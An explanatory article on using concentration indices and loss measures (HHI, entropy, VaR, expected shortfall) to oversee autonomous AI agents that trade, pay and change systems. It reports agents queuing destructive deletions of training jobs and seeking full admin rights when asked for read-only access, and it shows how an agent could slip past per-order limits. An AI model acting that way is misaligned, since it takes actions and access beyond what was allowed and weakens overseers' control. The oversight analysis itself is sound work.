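# Concentration and risk summaries for overseeing what autonomous AI agents hold and do

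## What would an overseer be summarising, and why use a few numbers?

A risk summary is a small set of numbers used in place of a long record of holdings and actions. Banks and investment funds have used such numbers for decades to oversee traders who make too many deals for a manager to read individually, and economists use similar numbers to describe how much of a market a few firms control. AI systems now trade, make payments, use computing power and change databases on other people's behalf, often many times between human checks. This makes the same tools appealing for overseeing AI agents, but it is less clear whether they work. Most of the research is in preprints from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from people who built the system they describe.

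### Agents, ledgers and exposure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Oversight needs a slightly narrower definition, in which an agent takes actions with outside effects without anyone approving each one. OpenAI's new payment tool, ChatGPT Wallet, does not yet meet this definition, because the user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits and categories that they choose.

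The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that bears its losses. The overseer uses reports about the agent to decide whether to let it continue, limit it or stop it. Someone who connects an agent to their own trading account is both. In a firm the two roles are usually separate, and the overseer may never have seen the agent's instructions.

Overseers work from a ledger, a record of holdings and actions from which they or someone else can compute a summary. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full one. Their company ran DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their owners' real ether, a cryptocurrency. For each decision, the system stored the owner's settings, the prompt, the model's reasoning, the proposed order, the result of the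 automatic checks, the portfolio at that moment and the outcome on the blockchain. Commercial ledgers can be simpler. The audit trail that the payments company Wirex offers with its Navoka agent records which rule each payment ran under, who approved it and why, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*.

A holding is something the agent has, and an action is something it does. Exposure is the amount the principal could lose through either, and face value is often a poor guide to it. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, counts each swap of one token for another towards a 24-hour outflow total. Someone who swaps $10 of one token for a second, then swaps the second for a third, adds $20 to the total but could never have lost more than about $10. Face value can also understate exposure, and by much more. A command that deletes a customer database has no price attached,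 and a futures contract can lose more than the deposit behind it.

Suppose a firm gives an agent $100,000 to manage, and the agent holds it in five assets:

| Asset | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 40% |
| B | $30,000 | 30% |
| C | $10,000 | 10% |
| D | $10,000 | 10% |
| E | $10,000 | 10% |

These five lines are the holdings, and the actions are the trades that produced them, which might run to several hundred more lines. The table does not show exposure. If asset A is a token that reliably stays at one dollar, the firm might lose a few hundred dollars on it in a bad month, but if A is a speculative coin, the firm could lose most of the $40,000.

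Money and positions are the easiest resources to record because they have prices. Compute has a price when an agent buys it, but the work running on it is harder to value. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, describes a long internal session in which the agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check stopped the deletions. The announcement also describes an agent that was told to set up read-only access to billing and sought a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The agent had not spent or broken anything, but the role would have let it do more, and an overseer who tracked only money would not have seen the change.

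Irreversible actions can involve any of these resources. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes, partly by whether they can be undone. Overwriting a record whose old value is kept belongs to a different class from permanently deleting a table. Actions that bind an outside party, such as a commitment to a vendor, have their own class even when they also move money, because the agent's operator cannot reverse them alone.

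### Why reading every action fails

DX Terminal Pro generated about 7.5 million model calls and roughly 300,000 blockchain actions in three weeks, or about ten actions a minute around the clock. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each action would need 2,500 hours, equivalent to about fifteen people working eight hours a day for all 21 days. That excludes the calls in which an agent looked at the market and did nothing. But the average agent accounted for fewer than 90 of those actions, and a diligent owner could have read them all. Volume is mainly a problem for whoever watches many agents, such as the platform or a firm with a large fleet.

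Human attention is a problem even with a single agent. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces human approval with an automatic check. The testers also had little of their own to lose in the test environment, so people guarding their own systems might do better. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with people no longer reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

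According to the same announcement, users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger, so this is weak evidence about safety. It does suggest that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, which favours summaries.

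An automatic check on each action is the main alternative to human reading, and in Anthropic's study it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An overseer may well want one, but checking each action does not show what the agent now holds or how much the principal could lose, and someone still has to decide whether the agent should continue.

### The limits on sale in 2026

Companies that let agents spend money have mostly offered fixed limits. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened its accounts to customers' agents in June 2026. At launch Coinbase let an agent work inside an isolated portfolio and compared the arrangement to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account. The exchange announced a fuller set of "Agent Controls" on 11 November, as reported in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). There are three so far:

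- a maximum size for each trade, in dollars;
- a limit on the total the agent can trade in 24 hours;
- an "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost more than a percentage that the user sets.

A fourth control, over which kinds of product an agent may trade, is still to come. The Paypers, a payments news outlet, notes that the limits run on Coinbase's servers, so the agent cannot change them, and that the user still carries the risk of the agent's actions.

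Coinbase's spending limits have gaps, so they are an incomplete measure of risk. According to its documentation, the limits do not apply to closing a position, to exit orders attached to a trade, or to conversions and transfers between the user's own portfolios. If the user sets no limits, orders have no cap. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, without fees, so a market order can cost more than the estimate. Payments for data follow separate rules, with a ceiling of 5 USDC (a token worth about one dollar) per payment, and cannot be reversed after settlement.

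Cloudflare, which runs delivery and security services for much of the web, announced wallets for agents in the summer of 2026. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper lists guardrails that include an allowance, a set of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. Fortune (2026) described these guardrails as optional. At launch, customers could only reserve a name, with funding and payments to follow. Among other products, Wirex adds lists of permitted countries and a kill switch. The Indian company Cashfree lets users cap the number of payments and how long the authorisation lasts, according to The Paypers' *Cashfree launches Cashfree Wallet for AI agent payments*.

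Academic work on trading agents relies on similar tools. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested agents that placed orders in a historical, simulated or live market. It lists stop-loss limits and drawdown controls (which respond to a fall from an earlier peak) among the standard tools of risk control, and both act after losses have begun.

For small sums, fixed limits may be enough. Papper points out that an owner can worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000. If a wallet holds $10 and the agent can reach nothing else, the balance is a complete summary of what the owner could lose. Anything more elaborate is worth considering only when a principal wants to delegate more than it can comfortably lose.

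### What a view of the whole ledger adds

Each of these controls tests one quantity. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticises Cloudflare's design because every rule compares the current payment with a fixed limit, and no rule relates one payment to another, such as a ban on paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. A cap on 24-hour volume does add payments together, but it doesn't account for what the agent bought or already held.

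Suppose the firm with the five assets caps each order at $1,000 and each day's orders at $10,000, and sets the auto-stop at a 5% loss. Over twelve days, the agent sells everything except asset A and puts the proceeds into A. That takes $60,000 of sales and $60,000 of purchases, and if prices hold steady and fees are negligible, no order breaks a limit. A halving in the price of A would have cost the firm $20,000 at the start, but would now cost it $50,000. The auto-stop would not prevent that loss, because it stops new trades but leaves the firm's existing holdings in place. A daily measure of concentration would have risen throughout the twelve days, before the firm lost any money.

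Combining several ledgers can reveal patterns that no single ledger shows. Barton and colleagues report that on the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts (45%) bought the same token, one of only twelve available, within one hour. Each purchase was subject to a hard cap on trade size and would have looked ordinary in its owner's record, so the rush was visible only in the platform's combined record. The agents did not communicate, but they all ran on the same model and read the same market data. The researchers think this probably amplified the rush, though they did not isolate a cause. A count of buyers doesn't show how much money moved, so an overseer would also want the dollar amounts before deciding how much the episode mattered.

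### Alarms, limits and comparisons

An overseer can put a summary to three uses, and a number that suits one may be wrong for another.

A summary can serve as an alarm, so that a person knows when to look. Papper describes this for Cloudflare's wallets: when spending is unexpectedly fast, a human reviews it and either raises the limit or leaves it in place. An alarm can be fairly crude, since a false one takes a few minutes to check. But an overseer who gets too many will presumably start to dismiss them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

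A summary used as a limit blocks an action or stops the agent. The number must therefore be ready before the action goes ahead, and it must account for other actions under way at the same time. InfoQ notes that Cloudflare had not published how its allowance works when an agent makes several payments in parallel. Unlike an undisclosed alarm, a limit also gives the agent, or whoever built it, a reason to keep the number low by any available means.

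The third use is a report that compares agents with each other, or one agent before and after a change. Barton and colleagues computed measures such as the ratio of purchases to sales after the fact, to judge whether a new version of the system behaved as intended, and did not feed them back into live trading. Chen proposes comparing agents by reserves, meaning the capital that a principal would have to set aside before an agent could carry out a given share of its proposed actions. In his tests, the reserve for half of the actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across four settings. Speed matters little for such a report, but two agents' figures are comparable only if they use the same definitions, time period and treatment of unpriced actions.

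For all three uses, a summary should be compact enough that the overseer reads it every time. It should be checkable, so that someone other than the agent can recompute it from the ledger and get the same answer. It should also change when a severe loss becomes more likely or more severe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Anthropic's study of autonomy shows how hard it is to meet all three. Its headline figures are compact, but Claude rated the risk of each tool call, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could check the ratings only against internal data, where that was possible. The company also warns that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments, as when one ruinous call is averaged with a thousand harmless ones.

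Improving a summary on one of these points often makes it worse on another. Anyone with the five-asset ledger can confirm that two assets make up 70% of the money, but that figure would be the same whether the five assets were government bonds or speculative coins. To tell those cases apart, the overseer needs an estimate of how far each asset could fall, and two competent people with the same ledger can disagree about that estimate.

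## How is concentration turned into one number?

Most measures of concentration start by dividing each holding by the total, which gives shares p₁ to p_N that add up to 1. In the five-asset ledger, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A formula then combines the shares into one number. The common formulas differ mostly in how much weight they give to small holdings.

### The largest shares

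Assets A and B together make up 70%, which is the top-two share. More generally, the top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Economists call it the concentration ratio when they apply it to the firms in an industry, and they usually set k at 4, 8, 20 or 50. One advantage of the ratio, according to *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019), is that it works even when data on some firms are missing. The largest share on its own shows an overseer how much of its money the firm would lose if that asset became worthless. In the ledger, this is 40%, the share held in asset A.

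A top-k share ignores how the top k divide their total and how the rest is divided. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a blog post, describes an industry in which one firm has half of all sales, three firms have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. The top-four share is 80%, the same as in an industry where four firms have 20% each. The largest share can hide a similar change in the ledger. If the agent sold asset D to buy more B, and sold E to buy more C, the firm would have 40% in A, 40% in B and 20% in C. The largest share would still be 40%, though the money would be in three assets instead of five.

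These flaws may matter less in practice than in theory. In *Measures of Concentration* (1967), Hall and Tideman judged the concentration ratio deficient on analytical grounds but found that its estimates for industries were not very different from those of the HHI. I would not assume that the two measures agree as well for agents' portfolios, because an agent can rearrange a portfolio in minutes, while industries change slowly.

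### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The HHI uses every share. It is the sum of the squares:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²

For the ledger, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28. It is 1 when everything is in one place and 1/N when N holdings are equal, so five equal holdings would score 0.20. Antitrust authorities work in percentages, which multiplies the result by 10,000, so 0.28 becomes 2,800.

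Squaring gives large holdings extra weight. Asset A is four times the size of asset C but contributes sixteen times as much to the index. An analyst can therefore leave out very small holdings with little error but has to measure the largest ones accurately. For an agent's ledger, an out-of-date price for A would distort the index more than several missing tokens worth a few dollars each. The HHI also distinguishes between the two industries with the same top-four share. The one with a dominant firm scores 0.282, and the other scores 0.162 if twenty small firms make up the rest of that industry.

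The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the idea in a 1945 book on foreign trade. He wanted an index that, unlike measures of income inequality, would rise both when shares were unequal and when there were few of them. Orris Herfindahl used nearly the same index in his 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Adajar and colleagues write that he did not know of Hirschman's work, but according to Conversable Economist, he cited it in a footnote. Hirschman took the square root of the sum, so the ledger would score 0.53 on his version and 0.28 on Herfindahl's. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

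The statistician Edward Simpson published the same sum in 1949 as a measure of diversity in ecology, and his interpretation shows why the shares are squared. If someone picks two dollars at random from the firm's $100,000, the chance that both are in asset A is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Adding the corresponding chances for all the assets gives 28%, which is the HHI. Adajar and colleagues argue that this interpretation makes the index less arbitrary than it looks, although they consider its link to market power unclear.

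An HHI of 0.28 is easier to picture as an effective number, which is 1/HHI. The ledger's effective number is 3.57, so it is as concentrated as a portfolio of about three and a half equal holdings. In the earlier example, the agent moved everything into asset A at $5,000 a day. If it sold asset B first, the effective number would fall to 3.39 after one day, 3.13 after two and 1.92 after six, when it would have sold all of B.

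Thresholds from competition law are a poor guide to which HHI values are worrying. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, the authorities presumed that a merger would probably increase market power if it raised the HHI by more than 0.02 to a level above 0.25. The ledger's HHI is already above 0.25, but the guidelines concern firms' power over prices, not how much a portfolio could lose.

### Removing the number of holdings

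The HHI mixes the number of holdings with how unequal they are. The ledger's 0.28 consists of 0.20, which any five equal holdings would score, and 0.08 from the differences in size. The normalised HHI keeps only the second part and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

normalised HHI = (HHI − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For the ledger this is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. The result measures evenness, which can be useful for comparing agents that have to hold different numbers of assets, but it is misleading as a measure of concentration. If the agent sells C, D and E and holds A and B in equal amounts, the HHI rises from 0.28 to 0.50, but the normalised HHI falls from 0.10 to 0, its best possible score.

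The normalised HHI also depends on the number of holdings, N, which may mean very little. Cryptocurrency wallets often collect tokens worth almost nothing. If the firm's account picked up 95 of them, N would go from 5 to 100 and the normalised HHI would rise from 0.10 to 0.27, even though almost all the money had stayed where it was. The ordinary HHI would hardly change.

### Entropy and the family of effective numbers

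Entropy comes from information theory, where it measures how hard it is to predict the next character in a stream of text. Applied to a ledger, it measures how uncertain someone would be about which asset a randomly chosen dollar is in:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

Entropy is 0 when one asset makes up the whole portfolio and ln N when N assets have equal shares. The ledger's entropy is 1.42, and raising e to that power gives an effective number of 4.13. This is higher than the HHI's 3.57 because entropy gives more weight to the three small holdings.

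Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that the number of species, entropy and Simpson's index all belong to one family, whose members differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. The economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed the same formula for industries in 1977:

N_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_N^q)^(1/(1−q))

The overseer chooses q. At q = 0 the formula counts the holdings, so a $1 token matters as much as asset A. At q = 2 it gives 1/HHI. As q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share and ignores everything else. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it approaches e^E as q approaches 1. (Adajar and colleagues print this limit as E itself, apparently a slip, since they also give e^E as the effective number for entropy.)

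Suppose the agent replaces asset E with ten unrelated tokens worth $1,000 each. The count rises from 5 to 14 and the entropy-based number from 4.13 to 5.20. The HHI-based number rises only from 3.57 to 3.69, and the largest share does not change. Whether the portfolio is now much more diversified depends on what the overseer is worried about. An overseer who fears one large failure should probably ignore the ten tokens and use a high q or the largest share. Entropy makes more sense for an overseer who wants to notice when the agent gives up its smaller positions.

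Another index ranks the holdings from largest to smallest and weights each by its rank, which gives the ledger an effective number of 3.4. Adajar and colleagues found no strong theoretical reason to prefer the HHI to this index. They also compared several indices on the market for the cholesterol drug Lipitor as it lost patent protection in 2012 and generic versions appeared, and the indices showed very similar trends. This is only one market, but the result suggests that an overseer who picks a reasonable formula and keeps to it won't lose much.

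### What counts as one holding

All of these formulas take the list of holdings as given. Suppose assets C and D turn out to be tokens from the company that issued A. If the company fails, all three will probably fall together, so it makes sense to count them as a single holding of $60,000:

| Measure | Five separate assets | A, C and D as one |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 40% | 60% |
| Top-two share | 70% | 90% |
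| HHI | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Normalised HHI | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Effective number, entropy (q = 1) | 4.13 | 2.45 |
| Effective number, HHI (q = 2) | 3.57 | 2.17 |

Grouping the three assets lowers the HHI-based effective number by 1.40, while switching from entropy to the HHI lowers the effective number by only 0.56. The grouping rule therefore matters at least as much as the choice between these two formulas. Without a grouping rule, an overseer could be misled by an agent that splits a holding among several tokens from the same issuer.

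Merging two holdings with shares a and b adds 2ab to the HHI, so missing a link between large holdings understates the HHI the most. If C and D alone had shared an issuer, the HHI would have risen to just 0.30.

The right grouping depends on which failure the overseer is worried about. If the firm keeps all five assets in one account at one exchange, the same ledger has an HHI of 0.28 by asset, 0.46 by issuer and 1 by exchange. All three are correct, so the number is of little use unless the report also states the grouping.

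Banks face this problem with the companies they lend to. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, requires a bank to treat connected counterparties as one. The bank's total exposure to the group must not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb losses, and the bank must report any exposure of 10% or more of that capital.

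Counterparties are connected if one controls another, which the standard presumes when it owns more than half of the voting rights. They are also connected if one's financial trouble would probably spread to the other. Banks have to consider several signs of this, such as:

- one company gets at least half of its annual receipts from the other;
- one has guaranteed so much of the other's debt that it would probably default if it had to pay;
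- both rely on the same source for most of their funding and could not replace it.

A bank can treat two such companies separately if it shows its supervisor that one could survive the other's failure, for example by finding new customers in time. Investigating economic links takes work, so the Basel Committee sets a threshold and expects banks to look for them whenever exposure to a single counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital. An overseer of agents could adopt a similar threshold and investigate only the larger holdings.

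The standard also covers investments whose contents are unclear. A bank that invests in a fund generally has to identify each sizeable asset inside it and add that asset to its other exposures to the same company. If the bank cannot identify the assets and the investment is more than 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital, it assigns the whole amount to an "unknown client". All unknown exposures count as one counterparty, with the same 25% limit. An overseer could do the same with tokens whose issuer nobody has identified, so missing information would raise the measured concentration instead of lowering it.

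Under the bank rules, a bank that depends on several third parties for one investment, such as a fund manager and a guarantor, may have to count the full investment against each of them. That works for a limit on each group, but not for the HHI, which needs shares that add up to 1. An overseer worried about both issuers and exchanges would have to compute the HHI twice, once for each.

The bank rules also divide by capital, whereas a concentration index divides by total holdings, so it stays the same if every holding doubles. The $40,000 in asset A is 40% of the agent's portfolio, but it is 2% of capital for a firm with $2 million and 20% for a firm with $200,000. The percentages of capital are more useful for judging whether the firm would survive losing the $40,000.

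### Holdings that move together

Grouping counts two assets as either one holding or two, while correlation measures how closely their returns move together. The correlation is 0 when the returns have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect proportion.

Suppose that every asset has the same variance, a standard measure of how widely its returns vary, and that every pair of assets has the same correlation r. The variance of the portfolio, as a fraction of the variance of one asset, is then:

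HHI + r × (1 − HHI)

With no correlation, this is simply the HHI. It gives the squares a justification in finance that does not depend on any theory of competition: a portfolio of uncorrelated assets with an HHI of 0.28 has 28% of the variance of a single asset. For N equal holdings the HHI is 1/N, and turning the expression upside down gives the effective number of independent holdings:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

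Five equal holdings count as 5 when the correlation r is 0, 2.78 when it is 0.2 and 1.19 when it is 0.8. At 0.8, adding more holdings hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.25. A thousand such assets would offer less protection than two independent ones. The five-asset ledger, whose shares are unequal, has an effective number of 1.17.

The same arithmetic applies to a fleet of agents. Five agents whose returns have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 provide little more diversification than one, which is a concern if agents running on the same model tend to buy the same assets.

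The adjustment makes the summary harder to check. Anyone can recompute the HHI from the ledger, but correlations are estimated from past prices, so they depend on how many months of prices the analyst uses and whether the returns are daily or weekly. The formula also assumes that all the assets are equally variable, which is false for a portfolio containing both a stable dollar token and a speculative coin. An analyst can drop this assumption, but then has to estimate a variance for every asset and a correlation for every pair, which means 10 correlations for five assets and 4,950 for a hundred.

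Correlation does not replace grouping either. Two dollar tokens with reserves at the same bank might show almost no correlation, because in normal times their prices barely move and the small movements are mostly noise. If the bank failed, both could collapse on the same day. Grouping the tokens by bank would reveal this shared risk even when past prices do not. I would therefore start with grouped shares and report the correlation-adjusted number beside them, with the period it covers.

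### From holdings to actions

The same formulas work for actions once the overseer decides what to count. Suppose an agent makes one payment to each of 100 suppliers, $10 to 99 of them and $9,010 to the other. The HHI is 0.01 (an effective number of 100) if the overseer counts payments, and 0.81 (an effective number of 1.23) if the overseer counts dollars. Counting dollars usually reflects exposure better, but a simple count may be better for actions without a price, such as changes to a database.

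An agent can also concentrate power without carrying out any action itself, by deciding which options a person gets to see. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, propose a measure of this called the Selection Risk Index. The authors work at the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander and tested the index on a system they designed themselves. They define it as:

SRI = the largest value, over all options y, of P(y ∈ S) − 1/|S|

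Here S is the set of options the system shows, |S| is the number of options in S, and P(y ∈ S) is how often option y appears in S across repeated runs. The paper interprets 0 to mean that the system favours no option, and higher values to mean that it favours at least one.

The system was meant to stop an agent from steering the choice of candidates. A separate program listed the candidates, which were financial AI agents described by features such as risk and stability. The agent under test could score the candidates and write reasons for and against them, but it could not add or remove any. A fixed procedure then filtered the list and made the final selection partly by lottery, using random numbers that the agent could not see in advance.

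The researchers ran 15 tasks across fraud detection, payments monitoring and quarterly business reviews. They compared the full system with variants that had some part switched off or stressed, and tested each version against five kinds of attack, such as inflating a favoured candidate's scores.

The full system had an average index of 0.814. Disabling a safeguard hardly affected the index in the variants that still produced output, which ranged from 0.786 to 0.828. Removing the rule that kept the options diverse lowered the index to 0.787, a better score, even though attacks succeeded more often (57% of the time, up from 45%). Two variants scored a perfect 0 because they blocked every option. An overseer who saw only the index would have learned little about which version was safer.

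de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge that selection remained concentrated, but argue that the system did its job because no agent could guarantee that its preferred option would appear. The index gives this claim little support. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/|S|, and an average of 0.814 is possible only if at least some sets contained six or more options. With exactly six, it would mean that the favourite appeared about 98% of the time.

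A more basic problem may be that the formula subtracts 1/|S|, which makes sense only when the system picks one option from the set. If a system always shows the same six options, each appears with probability 1 and the index is 0.83, even though the system treats all six identically. When a system shows several options, the fair benchmark is the number shown divided by the number of candidates.

The paper cautions that the normalisation depends on how many options the system shows, and that another formula might work better when this number varies. An option that appears 90% of the time scores 0.4 in a set of two and 0.8 in a set of ten. The paper also notes that most combinations of variant and attack were run only a few times, with a small, fixed pool of candidates that could have exaggerated the concentration. Until someone tests a corrected formula, an overseer would do better to report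 how often each option appears, how many candidates there were, and how many the system showed.

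## How is possible loss turned into one number?

A concentration index describes how an agent has divided the money, but not how much of it the principal could lose. Banks and funds estimate possible loss, most often with value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). Both require someone to judge how likely different losses are. A cruder measure, the worst loss an agent could incur, doesn't use probabilities.

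### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Let X be the loss on a portfolio over a fixed period, such as a day, with gains counted as negative losses. VaR at level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least α:

VaR_α(X) = min{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α}

If the one-day 99% VaR is $5,000, the firm has at most a 1% chance of losing more than $5,000 in a day. VaR does not measure how large a loss above $5,000 could be, so a firm with this VaR could lose $5,100 or its whole portfolio on a bad day.

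ES is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% for a 99% ES. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, define it as the average of VaR over every level from α to 1:

ES_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_q(X) dq, from q = α to q = 1

Analysts estimate both measures in three main ways. The simplest is to apply past price changes to today's holdings. Suppose the firm has 100 days of price changes for the assets in its ledger. For each day, an analyst works out how much today's portfolio would have gained or lost, then sorts the 100 results. Say the six largest losses are $9,000, $5,000, $4,000, $3,500, $3,500 and $3,000. The firm would have lost $3,000 or less on 95 of the 100 days, so the 95% VaR is $3,000. The 95% ES is the average loss on the five worst days, or $5,000. If the largest loss had been $29,000 instead of $9,000, the VaR would still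 be $3,000, but the ES would be $9,000.

The agent's past profits and losses are a poor substitute for this calculation, because they may come from a portfolio it no longer holds. Once the agent has spent twelve days moving everything into asset A, the firm needs to know how the price of A behaves, and the old portfolio's earnings are of little help.

An analyst can also assume that losses follow a distribution with a known shape. If daily losses are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $2,000, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or about $4,650, and the 99% ES is 2.67 standard deviations, or about $5,330. This takes less data, but the answer depends on the assumed shape. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, used two models to forecast the one-day loss on $1 million invested in the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Both models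 used almost 33 years of daily returns, from 1980 to 2012. They differed only in that one assumed a normal distribution and the other assumed a distribution with fatter tails, in which extreme days are more common. The 99% ES was $23,546 with the normal distribution and $27,863, or 18% more, with the fatter-tailed one.

Simulation is useful when the value of a holding does not move in proportion to a price, as with options, or when there are few past examples of the loss. The analyst writes a model of prices and defaults, draws perhaps 10,000 possible futures from it and revalues the portfolio in each one. The 99% ES is the average of the 100 largest losses. A simulation can include events that have never happened, but only if the analyst thinks to include them. If the model treats assets A, C and D as unrelated when they share an issuer, simulating more futures will not correct the mistake.

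All three methods usually assume that the portfolio stays the same for the whole period. That may be reasonable for a bank's positions overnight, but not for an agent that keeps trading. An overseer could also simulate the agent's future trades, but this requires a model of how the agent behaves under stress, which few overseers will have.

### Two loans and the case against VaR

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". If ρ(X) is the measured risk of a loss X, the properties are:

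- monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y), so a portfolio that never loses more than another is no riskier;
- translation invariance: ρ(X − a) = ρ(X) − a, so adding $100 in cash lowers the risk by $100;
- positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0, so doubling every holding doubles the risk;
- subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two portfolios never produces more risk than they had separately.

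Positive homogeneity is doubtful for large positions in thinly traded tokens, because selling twice as much can push the price down further and more than double the loss. But most of the debate has been about subadditivity, which ES satisfies and VaR does not.

Suppose a firm makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing $100. Each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing, which is more than 95%, so its 95% VaR is $0. The chance that neither loan loses money is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. This is less than 95%, so the 95% VaR for the two loans together rises to the next possible loss, $100.

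The 95% ES of one loan is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The firm loses $100 in 4% of cases and nothing in another 1%, so the average is $80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both loans default and the firm loses $200, plus 4.84% in which it loses $100. The ES is therefore (0.0016 × $200 + 0.0484 × $100) / 0.05, or $103.20, well below the $160 total for the two loans measured separately.

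The contrast is sharper if the firm lends the full $200 to a single borrower:

| Lending | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of $100 | $0 | $80 |
| Two independent loans of $100 | $100 | $103.20 |
| One loan of $200 | $0 | $160 |

The firm's VaR is lowest when it puts everything in one place. *On the Necessity of Five Risk Measures* (Guégan and Tarrant, 2018) gives the same example with loans of $1 million and $2 million. Diversifying raises VaR here because a second borrower pushes the probability of some loss over the 5% threshold. VaR does not account for the fact that the loss will usually be half as large.

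ES cannot fail in this way. In the 5% of cases where the pair loses the most, the average loss on the first loan cannot exceed $80, its average over its own worst 5% of cases. The same is true of the second loan, so the pair's ES cannot exceed $160. The argument works for any two portfolios.

A higher confidence level solves the problem for some loans but not others. At 99%, the VaR is $100 for each of these loans and $100 for the pair. But if each loan's chance of default were 0.8% instead of 4%, the 99% VaR would again be $0 for each loan and $100 for the pair.

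Wang and Zitikis add a property they call no reward for concentration. If two holdings suffer their worst losses in the same event, the risk of the pair should equal the sum of the separate risks. Two $100 loans that always default together have an ES of $160, the same as one $200 loan, so splitting the money between them does not reduce the measured risk. Wang and Zitikis prove that ES is the only kind of measure that combines this property with three more technical ones. They do not claim that this proves ES is the best choice for everyone, since a regulator who rejects one of the properties may prefer another measure.

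### Why Basel changed and why some object

The Basel Committee once based capital for banks' trading positions on a ten-day 99% VaR. Under its Basel II rules, a bank had to hold the larger of its latest VaR and at least three times the average over the previous 60 days. The supervisor set the multiplier according to how well the bank's past forecasts had matched its losses. After the financial crisis of 2007, the Committee added a second VaR calculated for stressed markets. In 2013 it proposed replacing VaR with a 97.5% ES, and in 2016 it confirmed the change. Wang and Zitikis quote the stated aim as "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'".

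When the Committee replaced VaR with ES, it lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. For normally distributed losses, 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% ES is 2.34, so a bank with such losses would need almost the same capital as before, while a bank whose losses had fatter tails would need more.

Kou and Peng argue that ES was the wrong replacement for VaR. They prefer the median shortfall, which is the median of the tail losses, whereas ES is their mean. Losses exceed the median of the worst 1% only 0.5% of the time, so the 99% median shortfall is the same as the 99.5% VaR. This partly answers the complaint that VaR doesn't reflect the size of extreme losses, because an overseer who wants to know about losses beyond the 99% VaR can look at VaR at a higher level.

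They give two reasons. One is that an overseer can score competing forecasts of VaR, and therefore of median shortfall, against actual losses to see which method is better, while no such score exists for ES on its own. The other is robustness, meaning that a small change in the data or the model should produce only a small change in the result. Kou and Peng consider robustness indispensable for a measure with legal force. Without it, two banks with the same portfolio could face very different requirements because they chose different models. Their forecasts for the $1 million of shares show how much each measure depended on the model:

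| Measure | Normal distribution | Fatter tails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $20,483 | $22,011 | 7% |
| 97.5% ES | $20,586 | $22,690 | 10% |
| 99.5% VaR (99% median shortfall) | $22,738 | $25,807 | 14% |
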